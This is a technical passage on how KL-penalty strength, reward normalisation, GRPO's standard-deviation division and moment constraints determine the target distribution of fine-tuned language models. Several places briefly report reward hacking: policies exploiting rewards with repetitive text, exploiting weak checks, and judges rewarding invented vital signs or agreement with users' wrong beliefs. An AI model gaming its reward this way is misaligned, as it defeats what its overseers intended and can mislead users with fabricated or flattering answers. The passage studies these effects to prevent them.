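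The team chose this β because human ratings of the outputs were best at a β of around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. They also tested whether a larger β would reverse the drop in scores on public language benchmarks that training caused. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even a β of 2.0 did not fully restore the scores, and it significantly lowered the reward. Mixing in training on ordinary pretraining text worked better, so the final models used that too. This adds a third term to their objective, so the optimum is no longer an exponential tilt of the reference model.

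*Llama 2* (2023) describes a fuller normalisation for Meta's chat models. The reward models output numbers between 0 and 1, which the team converted back to log-odds and then whitened by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The stated purpose was to stabilise training and balance the reward against the KL penalty. The team set β to 0.01 for the 7B and 13B models and 0.005 for the 34B and 70B models. A reward gap of one standard deviation between two responses then multiplies their odds by e¹⁰⁰ in the smaller models' target and by e²⁰⁰ in the larger models'.

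The team whitened the scores after combining two reward models. The safety model supplied the score for prompts tagged as risky and for any response it rated below 0.15, and the helpfulness model supplied the rest. The standard deviation therefore depends on the mix of prompts. If a team adds risky prompts with widely spread safety scores, the larger standard deviation shrinks every gap in helpfulness and weakens the tilt towards helpful answers.

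The scale also depends on whose responses supply the mean and standard deviation. Ziegler and colleagues used responses from the reference model, which stays the same throughout training. If a pipeline uses the current policy's responses instead, the standard deviation shrinks as the policy concentrates. For a policy that matches the four-response tilt at β = 0.1, the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.0095, so whitening would multiply every gap between scores by about 105. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) reports that such shifting statistics destabilise early training, and its pipeline for medical models freezes each reward's mean and standard deviation before adding the rewards together. *MPO* (2025) describes normalisation as the usual practice in work with several rewards, either by mean and standard deviation or relative to a human-written response. With several rewards, normalisation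 also determines how much of one reward is equivalent to a given amount of another.

### Holding the divergence constant

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. Fully trained policies would all have reached the same tilt, so the variation is itself a sign that training had not converged. For some experiments they therefore chose a divergence and let a controller adjust β:

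e = (KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

β rises when the policy has moved too far, which pulls it back, and falls when the policy hasn't moved far enough. One update changes β by at most 2%, so a tenfold increase takes at least 117 updates.

The controller makes the reward's unit irrelevant in the long run. If someone doubles all the scores, the policy starts to drift further from the reference model, and the controller raises β until it has doubled too, which takes at least 36 updates. The engineer now chooses a number of nats instead of a temperature, such as the 8 nats that Ziegler and colleagues used in one set of tests. (The next section gives the exact relation between β, mean reward and divergence.)

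*Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) uses adaptive control more loosely. The team tried starting values of β from 0.2 to 0.4 and discarded every run that ended with a divergence above 20, because those runs tended to produce repetitive text that exploited the reward. The team chose this cut-off by looking at outputs, and it mattered more than the starting β.

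### Soft actor-critic

Robotics researchers went through the same change with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that trains a policy to maximize reward plus entropy, a measure of how random the policy's actions are. For a single decision, the optimal policy is proportional to exp(reward/temperature), an exponential tilt of a uniform reference model. For a sequence of decisions, the expected future return replaces the reward.

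The first *Soft Actor-Critic* paper (2018) kept the temperature fixed and scaled the rewards instead. The team found that reward scale was the only setting they had to tune, and they had to tune it for each task. If the rewards were too small, the policy became nearly uniform and failed to exploit them. *Meta-SAC* (2020) describes the opposite failure, which occurs when the temperature is too low or, equivalently, the rewards are too large: the policy learns fast, becomes almost deterministic and gets stuck in a poor strategy because it has stopped exploring.

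Later that year, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) replaced this setting with a constraint. Rewards differ in size between tasks, and they also grow within a task as the policy improves, so a temperature that suits the start of training may not suit the end. The new version maximises reward subject to a minimum average entropy H. It adjusts the temperature α by taking small downhill steps on

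J(α) = α · (policy entropy − H).

The slope is the difference between the policy's entropy and the minimum. The temperature therefore falls when the entropy is above the minimum and rises when it is below. The constraint applies to the average entropy across situations, so the policy can be nearly deterministic where one action is clearly best and more random where several are about equally good.

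*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that modern versions usually set the temperature this way. Someone still has to choose the target entropy H. The common rule, which *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (2024) calls a heuristic, is minus the number of action dimensions, so a simulated humanoid with 21 joint controls gets −21 nats. (Entropy can be negative for continuous quantities.) If each control ranges from −1 to 1, an entropy of −1 nat per control corresponds to spreading actions evenly over about 18% of the range, a figure with no deeper justification. *Meta-SAC* objects that the target entropy needs tuning for each task, and *Decoupling regularization from the action space* points out that if no policy can reach the target, the temperature grows without limit.

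### Why published values of β can't be compared

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) used a fixed β of 0.001 and an off-the-shelf reward model to train models for about 420 updates. It used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), as did the InstructGPT and Llama 2 teams. The table shows how a score gap of 1 would affect each target distribution.

| Training run | Unit of the score | β | Odds factor for a gap of 1 |
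|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | log-odds of being preferred | 0.02 | e⁵⁰ |
| Llama 2, 7B and 13B | standard deviations | 0.01 | e¹⁰⁰ |
| Llama 2, 34B and 70B | standard deviations | 0.005 | e²⁰⁰ |
| PPO with an off-the-shelf reward model | that model's points | 0.001 | e¹⁰⁰⁰ |

Whether the largest Llama 2 models had a sharper target than InstructGPT depends on the standard deviation of the log-odds before whitening. If it was 1, the Llama 2 target was four times as sharp. If it was 4, a given gap in log-odds has the same effect on both targets, and if it was 10, InstructGPT's target was sharper.

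The finished models are also far from these targets. Llama 2's training lasted 200 to 400 iterations, and the team decided when to stop by testing the model on held-out prompts. The number of updates and the learning rate, as well as β, limited how far the policy moved. Two teams could use the same reward model, normalisation and β and still produce models with very different amounts of tilt.

### GRPO's division by the standard deviation

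Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, builds the normalisation into every update. For each prompt it samples a group of responses from the current policy, scores them, and replaces each score with

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Subtracting the mean is a standard way to make the updates less noisy. Dividing by the standard deviation is less common in reinforcement learning, though many PPO implementations do something similar for stability. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still does this, scoring responses along several dimensions of preference and dividing by the group's standard deviation in each one.

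Like the KL controller, the division makes the reward's unit irrelevant, but it does so separately for each prompt. If eight essays score between 7.0 and 7.1, and eight others are spread in the same pattern between 2 and 9, the two groups get identical advantages. A learned reward model may not reliably distinguish the first eight essays, and the division then magnifies its errors to the size of real differences.

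With pass-or-fail rewards we can calculate the effect exactly. If a fraction p of responses pass, scores of 1 and 0 have mean p and standard deviation √(p(1−p)). A pass gets an advantage of (1−p)/√(p(1−p)) and a failure gets −p/√(p(1−p)), so the gap between them is

1 / √(p(1−p)).

| Pass rate | Standard deviation | Gap between pass and fail | Odds factor at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
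| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.30 | 3.3 | 28 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.10 | 10 | 23,000 |

Without the division, the gap would be 1 and the odds factor 2.7 in every row. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, describe the division as changing the effective temperature from β to β times the standard deviation. The effective temperature is therefore lowest for prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves. As a prompt's pass rate climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 during training, its effective temperature rises from 0.3β to 0.5β and then falls back to 0.3β.

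These figures assume large groups. In a group of eight with a single pass, the gap is 3.0, the largest possible for that size. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on that update except through the KL penalty. At a pass rate of 0.01, this happens 92% of the time.

### Where GRPO ends up

Since the temperature depends on the policy and the policy depends on the temperature, the end point of training is no longer a tilt at a β that someone chose. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses it by assuming that each round of training fully solves its own objective, with the advantages computed from the previous round's policy. Each round then produces an exponential tilt of the reference model, with a strength that depends on the last pass rate. Writing p_ref for the reference model's pass rate, the odds of passing after round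 n are

p_n / (1 − p_n) = p_ref / (1 − p_ref) · exp( 1 / (β √(p_{n−1}(1 − p_{n−1}) + ε)) ),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Mroueh proves that, under mild assumptions, the pass rate converges to a fixed point that is always higher than p_ref.

If we iterate this formula at β = 1 with ε = 0.00001, a prompt that starts at a pass rate of 10% goes to 76%, then 53%, and settles at 45%. One that starts at 50% rises to 88%, 96% and 99%, and ends at practically 100%, because each gain reduces the standard deviation and so strengthens the next tilt. One that starts at 1% jumps to 99.6% in one round and also ends near 100%. Real training takes small steps and shouldn't overshoot like this. Even so, the 10% prompt has a second stable end point near 100%, which the policy would reach if its pass rate rose above about 97%. The same reference model, reward and β can therefore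 lead to two different policies.

Vojnovic and Yun instead look for stationary policies, which a further update would leave unchanged, and they analyse the penalty as DeepSeek wrote it. GRPO estimates the divergence from the reference model with a formula whose value is right on average for KL(policy, π_ref) but whose gradient is not. Near a stationary policy, its gradient is that of KL(π_ref, policy). The result is

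π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − A(y)/β),

where A(y) is the response's average advantage under the policy itself. Probability therefore depends on the advantage through a reciprocal instead of an exponential, as in the alternative penalty that GX-Chen and colleagues studied. With two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and large groups, the stationary probability of the right answer is at least 1/(1 + β²), however rare it was in the reference model, as long as its probability there wasn't zero. The next table compares final pass rates at β = 1.

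| Reference pass rate | Plain tilt, scores of 0 and 1 | Mroueh's recursion | Vojnovic and Yun's stationary policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | near 100% | 51% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 59% |
| 50% | 73% | near 100% | 85% |

At the values of β used in practice, the differences mostly vanish. Vojnovic and Yun mention 0.04, then the default in a popular open-source library, for which their lower bound is 99.8%. With pass-or-fail rewards, the division therefore affects which prompts dominate the updates during training more than it affects the formal end point. The division matters more with graded scores, because it determines how finely the target distinguishes good answers from slightly better ones.

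Group size also affects the target. In a group of two, the better response always gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, so only the order of the scores matters. If the order of two responses is certain, the lower bound becomes 1 − β, or 96% at β = 0.04.

Vojnovic and Yun also consider two changes to the algorithm. Correcting the penalty so that its gradient matches that of KL(policy, π_ref) restores the exponential form, but if the division is kept, there can still be more than one solution, as in the recursion. Dropping the division while still subtracting the mean restores the ordinary reward term, apart from a factor of 1 − 1/G for groups of size G. With both changes, GRPO's target is a plain tilt again and depends on the reward's unit. In 2025, Zichen Liu and colleagues proposed leaving out the division, in a variant called Dr. GRPO, because the division gives extra weight to very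 easy or very hard prompts.

### Training without a penalty

Some pipelines drop the KL penalty. DAPO, a 2025 open recipe for reasoning models from a team led by ByteDance, does so because such models have to move far from their starting point anyway. Mroueh keeps the penalty in the analysis, citing evidence from Lambert and others that models exploit even rule-based checks when the penalty is weak.

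With β at zero, r/β is infinite for any reward scale. Any policy that always passes satisfies the objective, whether it gives one correct answer or a thousand, so which policy results depends on the training process. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models this process for GRPO. It groups responses into correct and incorrect types and gives each type a logit, an adjustable score from which the policy computes its probabilities. In this model, an update raises a correct type's logit in proportion to how often the policy samples that type. Common correct types therefore gain faster than rare ones, and the correct type that was most likely at the start eventually has all the probability. An exponential tilt would have preserved the correct types' relative probabilities.

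In this model, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps plays the role of tilt strength. With a perfect checker, the share of wrong answers eventually falls as 4/(learning rate × steps)², so ten times as much training leaves a hundredth as many errors. Increasing the tilt strength, 1/β, reduces errors much faster, since with pass-or-fail scores the odds of failure shrink exponentially as 1/β grows.

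Errors in the checker multiply the gap in average advantage between correct and wrong answers by J, the rate at which correct answers pass minus the rate at which wrong ones do. A checker that passes 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has J = 0.5. Rad and colleagues predict that if J is positive, the policy learns more slowly but reaches the same final accuracy, and that if J is negative, it ends up always wrong. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted. A KL penalty would change the first prediction, because in a plain tilt, random checking errors reduce the average reward gap between correct and wrong answers from 1 to J. The final policy would then make more mistakes, and more training wouldn't help.

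### Changing the strength after training

Finding a good β by trial means training a model for every value. Decoding-time realignment, which Tianlin Liu, Shangmin Guo and colleagues proposed in 2024, makes the search cheaper by mixing two models when they generate text. Suppose training has reached the tilt p_β. Raise the reference model's probabilities to the power 1 − w and the trained model's to the power w, then multiply them:

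π_ref(y)^(1−w) · p_β(y)^w ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( w · r(y) / β ).

Mixing the two models with weight w gives the tilt at temperature β/w. A weight of 0 gives the reference model, 1 gives the trained model, and values above 1 extrapolate to a stronger tilt than the trained model's. For the four responses, mixing the reference model and the β = 1 tilt with w = 0.5 gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.26, 0.29 and 0.24, which is the tilt at β = 2. The calculation doesn't require reward scores, because the trained model's probabilities reflect them.

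Normalizing the product over all possible texts is infeasible, so the method mixes the two models' logits one token at a time. This is only an approximation, for the same reason that sharpening each token separately doesn't give the power distribution. Mixing also requires running both models. A team can try many weights on a set of prompts, pick the one whose outputs people like best, and then either keep mixing or train one model at the corresponding β.

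The weight w has no reward unit and measures strength relative to the trained model. If training stopped early, w = 0.5 gives a policy between the two models, but not the tilt at 2β. The method allows strengths to be compared with little compute, but it provides no standard for choosing one.

### How far to trust the score

One possible way to choose the temperature is by the accuracy of the reward. Suppose a judge's score is true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed over the reference model's responses. If half the variance of the scores is error, the best estimate of quality rises by only half a point for each point of score. Training on that estimate at temperature β is the same as training on the raw score at 2β. We can therefore use the judge's error to decide how much to raise the temperature, but we still need to know which temperature would suit a perfect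 judge. The calculation also assumes that the judge is equally reliable everywhere, but its worst errors may be on rare responses that the tilt makes common.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, deal with those rare responses by leaving the strength alone and repairing the judge. Experts can label only a few outputs, and the paper's question is which ones. Usually they label ordinary samples from the reference model, where the judge may look accurate. If r is the repaired reward, h the true one and λ the tilt strength, the paper proves that

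shortfall ≤ (λ/2) · coverage factor · variance of (h − r).

The shortfall is how much worse the trained policy does on the true penalised objective than the best policy at the same λ. The variance is over the distribution that supplied the labelled outputs. The coverage factor is large if that distribution rarely produces outputs that the final policy could produce often.

Envelope sampling assumes that the true and repaired rewards differ from the judge's by no more than certain limits. For each output, it computes the highest probability that the tilted distribution could assign under any reward within those limits. It then samples outputs for labelling in proportion to these maximum probabilities, which minimizes the worst-case coverage factor. In practice, one can train a model on the unrepaired judge, sample from it, and keep rare outputs at a higher rate than common ones.

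In one experiment, a small model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete documentation, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. Another model revised the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes, and the team then trained the small model against the revised judge. After training with ordinary samples, 19.8% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs, up from 1.6% before training. With envelope samples, the figure was 1.0%. Quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.651 before training, 0.563 after training with ordinary samples, and 0.658 with envelope samples. Envelope samples prevented the damage, but training with them brought no clear gain in quality.

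The other experiment used trivia questions where the user states a wrong belief and the judge rewards agreement. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and tilting it towards the judge's scores at λ = 4 raised its error rate to 37.7%. After 256 labels, the error rate was still above 33% with ordinary samples but 2.1% with envelope samples. Labelling every answer took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the original model.

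However, a simpler method, labelling plain samples from the model trained on the unrepaired judge, did well in both experiments because the judge overrated the bad outputs to a similar degree. The envelope did better when a judge overrated several kinds of rare output by different amounts. The clinical test used a language model in place of physicians. In general, nobody can verify the assumed limits on the judge's error. Sampling can also be inefficient. One simulation at λ = 2 needed about 240,000 draws for each output kept.

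Dandapanthula and colleagues set λ from whatever KL coefficient the training already uses. Their bound can't help choose λ, because the shortfall compares policies at the same λ, so a perfectly repaired judge would bring it to zero at every value of λ.

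## Targets specified by moments

An engineer who doesn't know the right temperature often knows what the finished model's outputs should look like. For example, half the biographies it writes should be about women, or nine in ten of its programs should pass their tests. Each of these is a moment constraint, a requirement on the average of some feature over the model's outputs. Many distributions meet such a requirement, and the natural choice is the one closest to the reference model. That distribution is also an exponential tilt, but the required average determines the strength of the tilt, so nobody has to pick a temperature.

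### The closest distribution with a given average

In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes asked what probabilities we should assign when we know only a few averages. He proposed the distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the averages, because any other would assume information we don't have. His best-known example is a die whose rolls average 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5. The maximum-entropy distribution makes each number 1.45 times as likely as the next lower number, so a one comes up 5% of the time and a six 35%. In 1975 Imre Csiszár studied the general problem, which allows any starting distribution, not just Jaynes's uniform one, and minimizes KL divergence from it instead of maximizing entropy. Csiszár called the solution an I-projection because finding it resembles dropping a perpendicular from a point onto a plane.

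Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, brought this to language models under the name Generation with Distributional Control, or GDC. They choose features φ₁ to φ_k, state the average each should have, and define the target as the distribution with those averages that has the lowest KL(policy, π_ref). This is the same divergence that RLHF uses as its penalty. By a theorem they adapt from a tutorial by Csiszár and Paul Shields, if any distribution has the required averages, exactly one is closest, and it has the form

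p(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( λ₁φ₁(y) + … + λ_kφ_k(y) ) / Z.

Some requirements, such as "every biography must be about a scientist", give certain responses zero probability. The formula then holds only as a limit in which some of the λs grow without bound.

With one feature the proof takes a few lines. Let p be the tilt whose average is the required value m, and let c be any other distribution with that average. Since log( p(y)/π_ref(y) ) = λφ(y) − log Z, averaging over c gives

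KL(c, π_ref) = KL(c, p) + λm − log Z.

Putting c = p makes the first term on the right zero, so λm − log Z must be KL(p, π_ref). Therefore

KL(c, π_ref) = KL(c, p) + KL(p, π_ref).

The first term on the right is positive unless c is p, so p is the closest. The equation has the same form as Pythagoras's theorem, with divergences in place of squared lengths.

We can check this on the four responses A to D, with scores 0 to 3. The tilt at λ = 1 has a mean score of 2.08 and a divergence from the reference model of 0.54 nats. A policy that gives D 69% of the time and A the other 31% has the same mean, but its divergence from the reference model is 1.26 nats. Up to rounding, the difference equals the policy's divergence from the tilt, which is 0.73 nats.

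### Solving for λ

The theorem doesn't provide the λs. Khalifa and colleagues find them by importance sampling, which uses samples from one distribution to estimate averages under another:

1. Draw a large batch of responses from the reference model.
2. Give each response the weight exp(λ·φ(y)), with λ still unknown.
3. Write the weighted average of each feature as a function of λ.
4. Adjust λ by gradient descent until these averages match the required ones.

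In a batch of 1,000 from the four-response model, about 400 are A, 300 are B, 200 are C and 100 are D. The weighted mean score is 1.0 at λ = 0, 1.55 at λ = 0.5 and 2.08 at λ = 1. In their experiments, Khalifa and colleagues stopped fitting λ once the squared gap between the weighted mean and its target was below 0.01. This tolerance is fairly loose, since a share could still be nearly ten percentage points off.

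*disco*, a software library for these methods (Kruszewski, Rozen and Dymetman, 2023), finds λ by minimising the divergence between the true target and the current guess. The gradient is the current average of each feature minus the required one, so the search raises λ for a feature that is too rare and lowers it for one that is too common.

Reweighting can't create examples that the batch lacks. If no response in the batch is about a female scientist, no λ will produce one. The problem gets worse with many requirements. In a simulation with 100,000 samples, Smith, Diamant and Trippe (*Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, 2025) found that the equations for λ usually had no solution once there were more than 30 requirements. With 2,500 samples from a protein model, they had to cut the number of requirements from 99 to 15.

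Their alternative doesn't solve for λ. It minimises

(average − m)² + w · KL(policy, π_ref),

where w is a small weight. The optimum is again a tilt, with λ = 2(m − average)/w, so the average always falls short of m by wλ/2. For the four responses, a required mean of 2.08 and w = 0.1 give λ = 0.95 and a mean of 2.04. This brings back a setting with a unit, because doubling the scores quadruples the squared gap and w must quadruple to match. But w has a safe direction that β lacks. As w shrinks, the target approaches the exact solution, whereas a shrinking β concentrates the target without limit.

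### Half the biographies about women

Khalifa and colleagues tested GDC on a version of GPT-2 that writes biographies in the style of Wikipedia. Roughly 7.4% of its biographies were about women. To raise this to 50%, the tilt has to multiply the odds that a biography is about a woman by 12.5, which corresponds to λ = 2.53 and a divergence of 0.65 nats from the original model. They then trained a policy towards this target.

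| Required together | Reference model | Required | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7.4% | 50% | about 36% |
| Art | about 10% | 40% | 32% |
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20% |
| Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10% |
| Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 12% |
| Science, with women at 50% | 1.2% | 100% | 75% |
| Women, with science at 100% | 7.4% | 50% | 29% |

The team imposed the four professions in a single run, and the last two rows also come from a single run. Every share moved in the right direction, but those that needed to change most fell well short of their targets. The targets for the four professions may have been harder to meet than they look. They add up to 100%, so if no biography counted under two professions, the shares of politicians and soldiers would have to be zero, which no finite λs can achieve.

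The shortfalls came mainly from training, as a follow-up shows in the case of scientists. In *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021) used the same target and trained policy. Of the texts that policy wrote, 69.0% were about scientists and 27.3% were about women. The team sampled texts from the policy and discarded some at random, with a higher chance of keeping those the target favours. When they kept one text in ten, 99.7% of the kept texts were about scientists and 44.8% were about women. When they kept one in a thousand, the figures were 99.8% and 49.5%.

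A requirement of this kind constrains only what the detector measures. Here a text counted as about a woman if female pronouns outnumbered male ones by a large enough margin, and as about a scientist if it contained certain words. The sampled "scientists" included a historian of labour law and a "social scientist, activist, poet".

### Changing the unit leaves the target alone

Suppose someone replaces every score r by a·r + b, with a positive, and restates the required mean m as a·m + b. Averages follow affine changes, since

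E[a·r + b] = a·E[r] + b.

A distribution therefore has mean m in the old units exactly when it has mean a·m + b in the new ones. The same distributions meet the requirement, and the reference model is unchanged, so the same distribution is closest to it. The exponents λ′(a·r + b) and λr can then differ only by a constant, which normalisation removes, so λ′ = λ/a.

For the four responses, scores of 0 to 3 and a required mean of 2.08 give λ = 1. If we change each score r to 5r + 2, the scores become 2, 7, 12 and 17, and the required mean becomes 12.4. λ then becomes 0.2, and the probabilities are still 0.09, 0.17, 0.31 and 0.43. If the temperature were instead fixed at β = 1, the same change would raise D's share from 43% to 98.7%.

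The proof also works for negative a. If a team instead detects texts that aren't about women and requires them to make up 50% of samples, λ changes from 2.53 to −2.53 and the target stays the same.

Other monotone transformations do change the target. Squaring the four scores gives 0, 1, 4 and 9, which have a mean of 5.28 under the original target at λ = 1. If we require that mean for the squared scores, the closest distribution gives A 15% instead of 9% and D 47% instead of 43%. A moment constraint therefore doesn't undo the distortions that annotation can introduce, whatever mean we specify. For example, labels from a majority of five annotators stretch large score gaps more than small ones.

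### One curve, several labels

Moment constraints and temperatures lead to the same targets. For a given reward, the tilts of the reference model form a curve parameterized by λ. Dymetman shows that the mean score always rises with λ, because its derivative with respect to λ is the variance of the scores under the tilt. Each attainable mean therefore corresponds to exactly one λ. "Mean score 2.08", "β = 1" and "the highest-scoring distribution within 0.54 nats of the reference model" all describe the same distribution.

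With pass-or-fail scores the three labels have simple formulas. The tilt multiplies the odds of passing by e^λ, so if the reference model passes at rate p_ref and the target at rate μ,

λ = log( μ / (1 − μ) ) − log( p_ref / (1 − p_ref) ).

The divergence from the reference model is

KL = μ log( μ / p_ref ) + (1 − μ) log( (1 − μ) / (1 − p_ref) ).

Dymetman uses the formula for λ to argue that engineers should specify the pass rate rather than β. The table shows what a 90% pass rate requires and what happens if an engineer fixes λ at 2.2 instead.

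| Reference pass rate | λ needed for 90% | Equivalent β | KL in nats | Pass rate at λ = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4 | 0.23 | 1.76 | 50% |
| 50% | 2.2 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 90% |
| 90% | 0 | infinite | 0 | 99% |

Two experiments with the same β but different reference models have different targets, so comparing them confounds the target with the starting point. Specifying a pass rate instead of β allows the target pass rate to stay fixed when the reference model changes.

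λ is a poor guide to how much the model changes near the top of the range, too. If the reference model passes 10% of the time, moving the target from 90% to 99.9% more than doubles λ, from 4.4 to 9.1. The divergence rises only from 1.76 to 2.29 nats, and it can't exceed log 10, or 2.30, however large λ becomes.

The formula has the practical drawback of requiring p_ref to be known. Dymetman suggests estimating it by running the checker on a batch of reference responses, which requires few responses when passes are common. With 1,000 responses and a true pass rate of 10%, the standard error of λ is about 0.1. But if the true pass rate is 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that no response in the batch passes, in which case the formula gives an infinite λ.

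Graded scores have no such closed forms. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) gives a general expression for the divergence at strength λ, the integral from 0 to λ of

t · (variance of the score under the tilt at strength t) dt.

If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the variance is s² at every strength, so the mean rises by λs² and the divergence is λ²s²/2. Raising the mean by k standard deviations therefore requires a divergence of k²/2 nats, whatever the unit of the scores. For the four responses, the mean rises by 1.08 standard deviations, and the actual divergence of 0.54 nats is close to the 0.59 given by this rule. By the same rule, the 8 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed in one set of tests would raise the mean of a normally distributed score by at most four standard deviations.

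### Who chooses the average?

The choice of 50% or 90% can still be arbitrary, but setting a percentage instead of λ helps if the percentage means something outside the training run. Smith and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google, for children's stories about people with various professions. Only 18% of the stories about a lawyer featured a woman, although 41% of American lawyers were women in 2024. The team required equal numbers of men and women. If we leave out stories where the gender is unclear, that needs a λ of about 1.5, while matching the real profession would need about 1.15. People who have never heard of a KL penalty can argue about which target is better, and anyone can check the result by counting stories.

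The mean of a raw reward score has no such meaning, so nobody knows whether a mean of 2.08 is good. The invariance proof also assumes that someone restates the mean whenever the unit changes, which requires knowing a and b. If a team retrains its reward model and keeps the number 2.08, it changes the target, just as it would by keeping β. With Bradley-Terry scores, each prompt also has its own unknown constant, so a target mean of 2 on every prompt could require a steep tilt on one prompt and a negative tilt on another.

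The target's mean reward can be stated as a number of standard deviations above the reference model's mean, and this number does not change under affine changes to the reward. But the meaning of a standard deviation depends on how varied the reference model's responses are. A better option is to convert the reward into a frequency, such as how often people prefer the model's response to a fixed human-written one.

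Scores between 0 and 1 can be mistaken for frequencies. In a demonstration of *disco*, Kruszewski and colleagues tuned a chatbot so that its replies would average 0.8 on a personality classifier for extraversion and for three other traits. An average of 0.8 could mean that four replies in five are plainly extraverted, or that all are somewhat extraverted. In one example, the tuned chatbot answered a question about the best advice it had ever received with "Human beings do not belong to a single continent". The classifier scored this reply 0.86 for extraversion.

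A required mean also doesn't protect against errors in the reward, and the moment target fails in exactly the case where the tilt does. With the heavy-tailed scores that *Catastrophic Goodhart* studies, policies can reach any mean with arbitrarily little divergence, so no distribution with the required mean has the smallest divergence.

In practice, moment constraints often share the exponent with a reward that still has a temperature. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. It limits the average cost, solves for the multiplier that enforces the limit, and tilts the reference model by the reward minus the multiplier times the cost. Doubling every cost and the limit halves the multiplier and leaves the target unchanged. The constraint compensates only for the scale of the feature it constrains,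 so doubling the helpfulness reward still changes the target unless β doubles too.

### One average or one for every prompt

A requirement on a language model can apply to each prompt separately or only to the average over prompts. *disco* supports the averaged kind, with a single λ per feature for all prompts. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) likewise uses one multiplier per constraint for the whole distribution of prompts.

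A model can meet a requirement averaged over all prompts while failing it for every profession. Suppose a model always makes nurses women and lawyers men, and both kinds of prompt are equally common. Half its characters are women, so it already meets an averaged requirement of 50%, and λ is zero. Smith and colleagues therefore imposed parity for each profession separately.

Constraining the average pass rate, rather than each prompt's pass rate, puts the improvement where it requires the least KL divergence from the reference model. Suppose two equally common prompts have pass rates of 10% and 90% under the reference model. Requiring an average of 90% gives a shared λ of 3.6 and pass rates of 80% and 99.7%, with an average KL divergence of 0.73 nats. Requiring 90% on each prompt gives λs of 4.4 and 0, with an average of 0.88 nats. A team that cares about its overall success rate would prefer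 the first result, while a user with the hard prompt would prefer the second.

Separate requirements have two further problems. Nobody can list every future prompt, and training on some prompts doesn't reliably carry over to others. When Smith and colleagues tested six professions left out of training, four became significantly more balanced and two became less balanced.

The other problem is that requiring a pass rate means using as much tilt as is needed to reach it, even when the checker is too unreliable to justify that much. Suppose the reference model solves a hard problem once in 100,000 attempts, and the checker passes one wrong answer in 1,000. About 99% of the passing answers are then wrong. Requiring a 90% pass rate gives λ = 9.1 and a target that consists mostly of these wrong answers. With λ fixed at 2.2, the pass rate on this problem would stay below 1%. This is a reason to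 specify β instead, since it limits how far a score can move the model when the reference model hardly ever succeeds.

An exact requirement can make a model worse. If the reference model already passes 95% of the time, requiring exactly 90% gives λ = −0.75, and the target fails more often than the reference model. Requiring at least 90% avoids this, because when the reference model already meets a one-sided requirement, the closest distribution is the reference model itself and λ is zero. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proves that if a feature's average under the reference model is above m, requiring "at most m" gives the same closest distribution as requiring "exactly m".

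### A budget in nats

An engineer can also fix the KL divergence, as Ziegler and colleagues' controller does during training. The target is then the distribution with the highest mean score among those whose divergence doesn't exceed the fixed value. This choice is affine-invariant for much the same reason as a moment constraint. The fixed value doesn't depend on the scores, and an affine transformation of the scores with a positive multiplier doesn't change which distribution has the highest mean.

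*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives an example in which the unit cancels. The responses are equally likely numbers y, spaced evenly up to 1, and the reward is a constant plus (n − 1) log y divided by the tilt strength. Multiplying by the tilt strength cancels the division, so the target is proportional to y^(n−1) at every strength. Its divergence always stays within the budget of log n − (n − 1)/n nats.

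A divergence budget alone doesn't determine how good the outputs will be, though. With a budget of one nat, a model that passes 1% of the time can reach 36%, and one that passes 10% of the time can reach 69%. A model that passes half the time needs only 0.69 nats to pass every time, so the rest of the budget has no use. But a budget still limits how much the model changes when the reward is wrong. A team that trusts its checker and wants a certain standard of output therefore has reason to fix the pass rate, while a team that mainly fears exploiting a bad reward model has reason to fix the divergence.

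### Closest in what sense?

The last choice in the definition is the measure of closeness. Smith and colleagues chose KL divergence from many possibilities because it is tractable for several kinds of generative model. *Generating DDPM-based Samples from Tilted Distributions* (2026) derives the optimal tilt for other measures. KL divergence gives an exponential tilt, while the Rényi and Tsallis divergences, which generalise it, give power laws and related curves.

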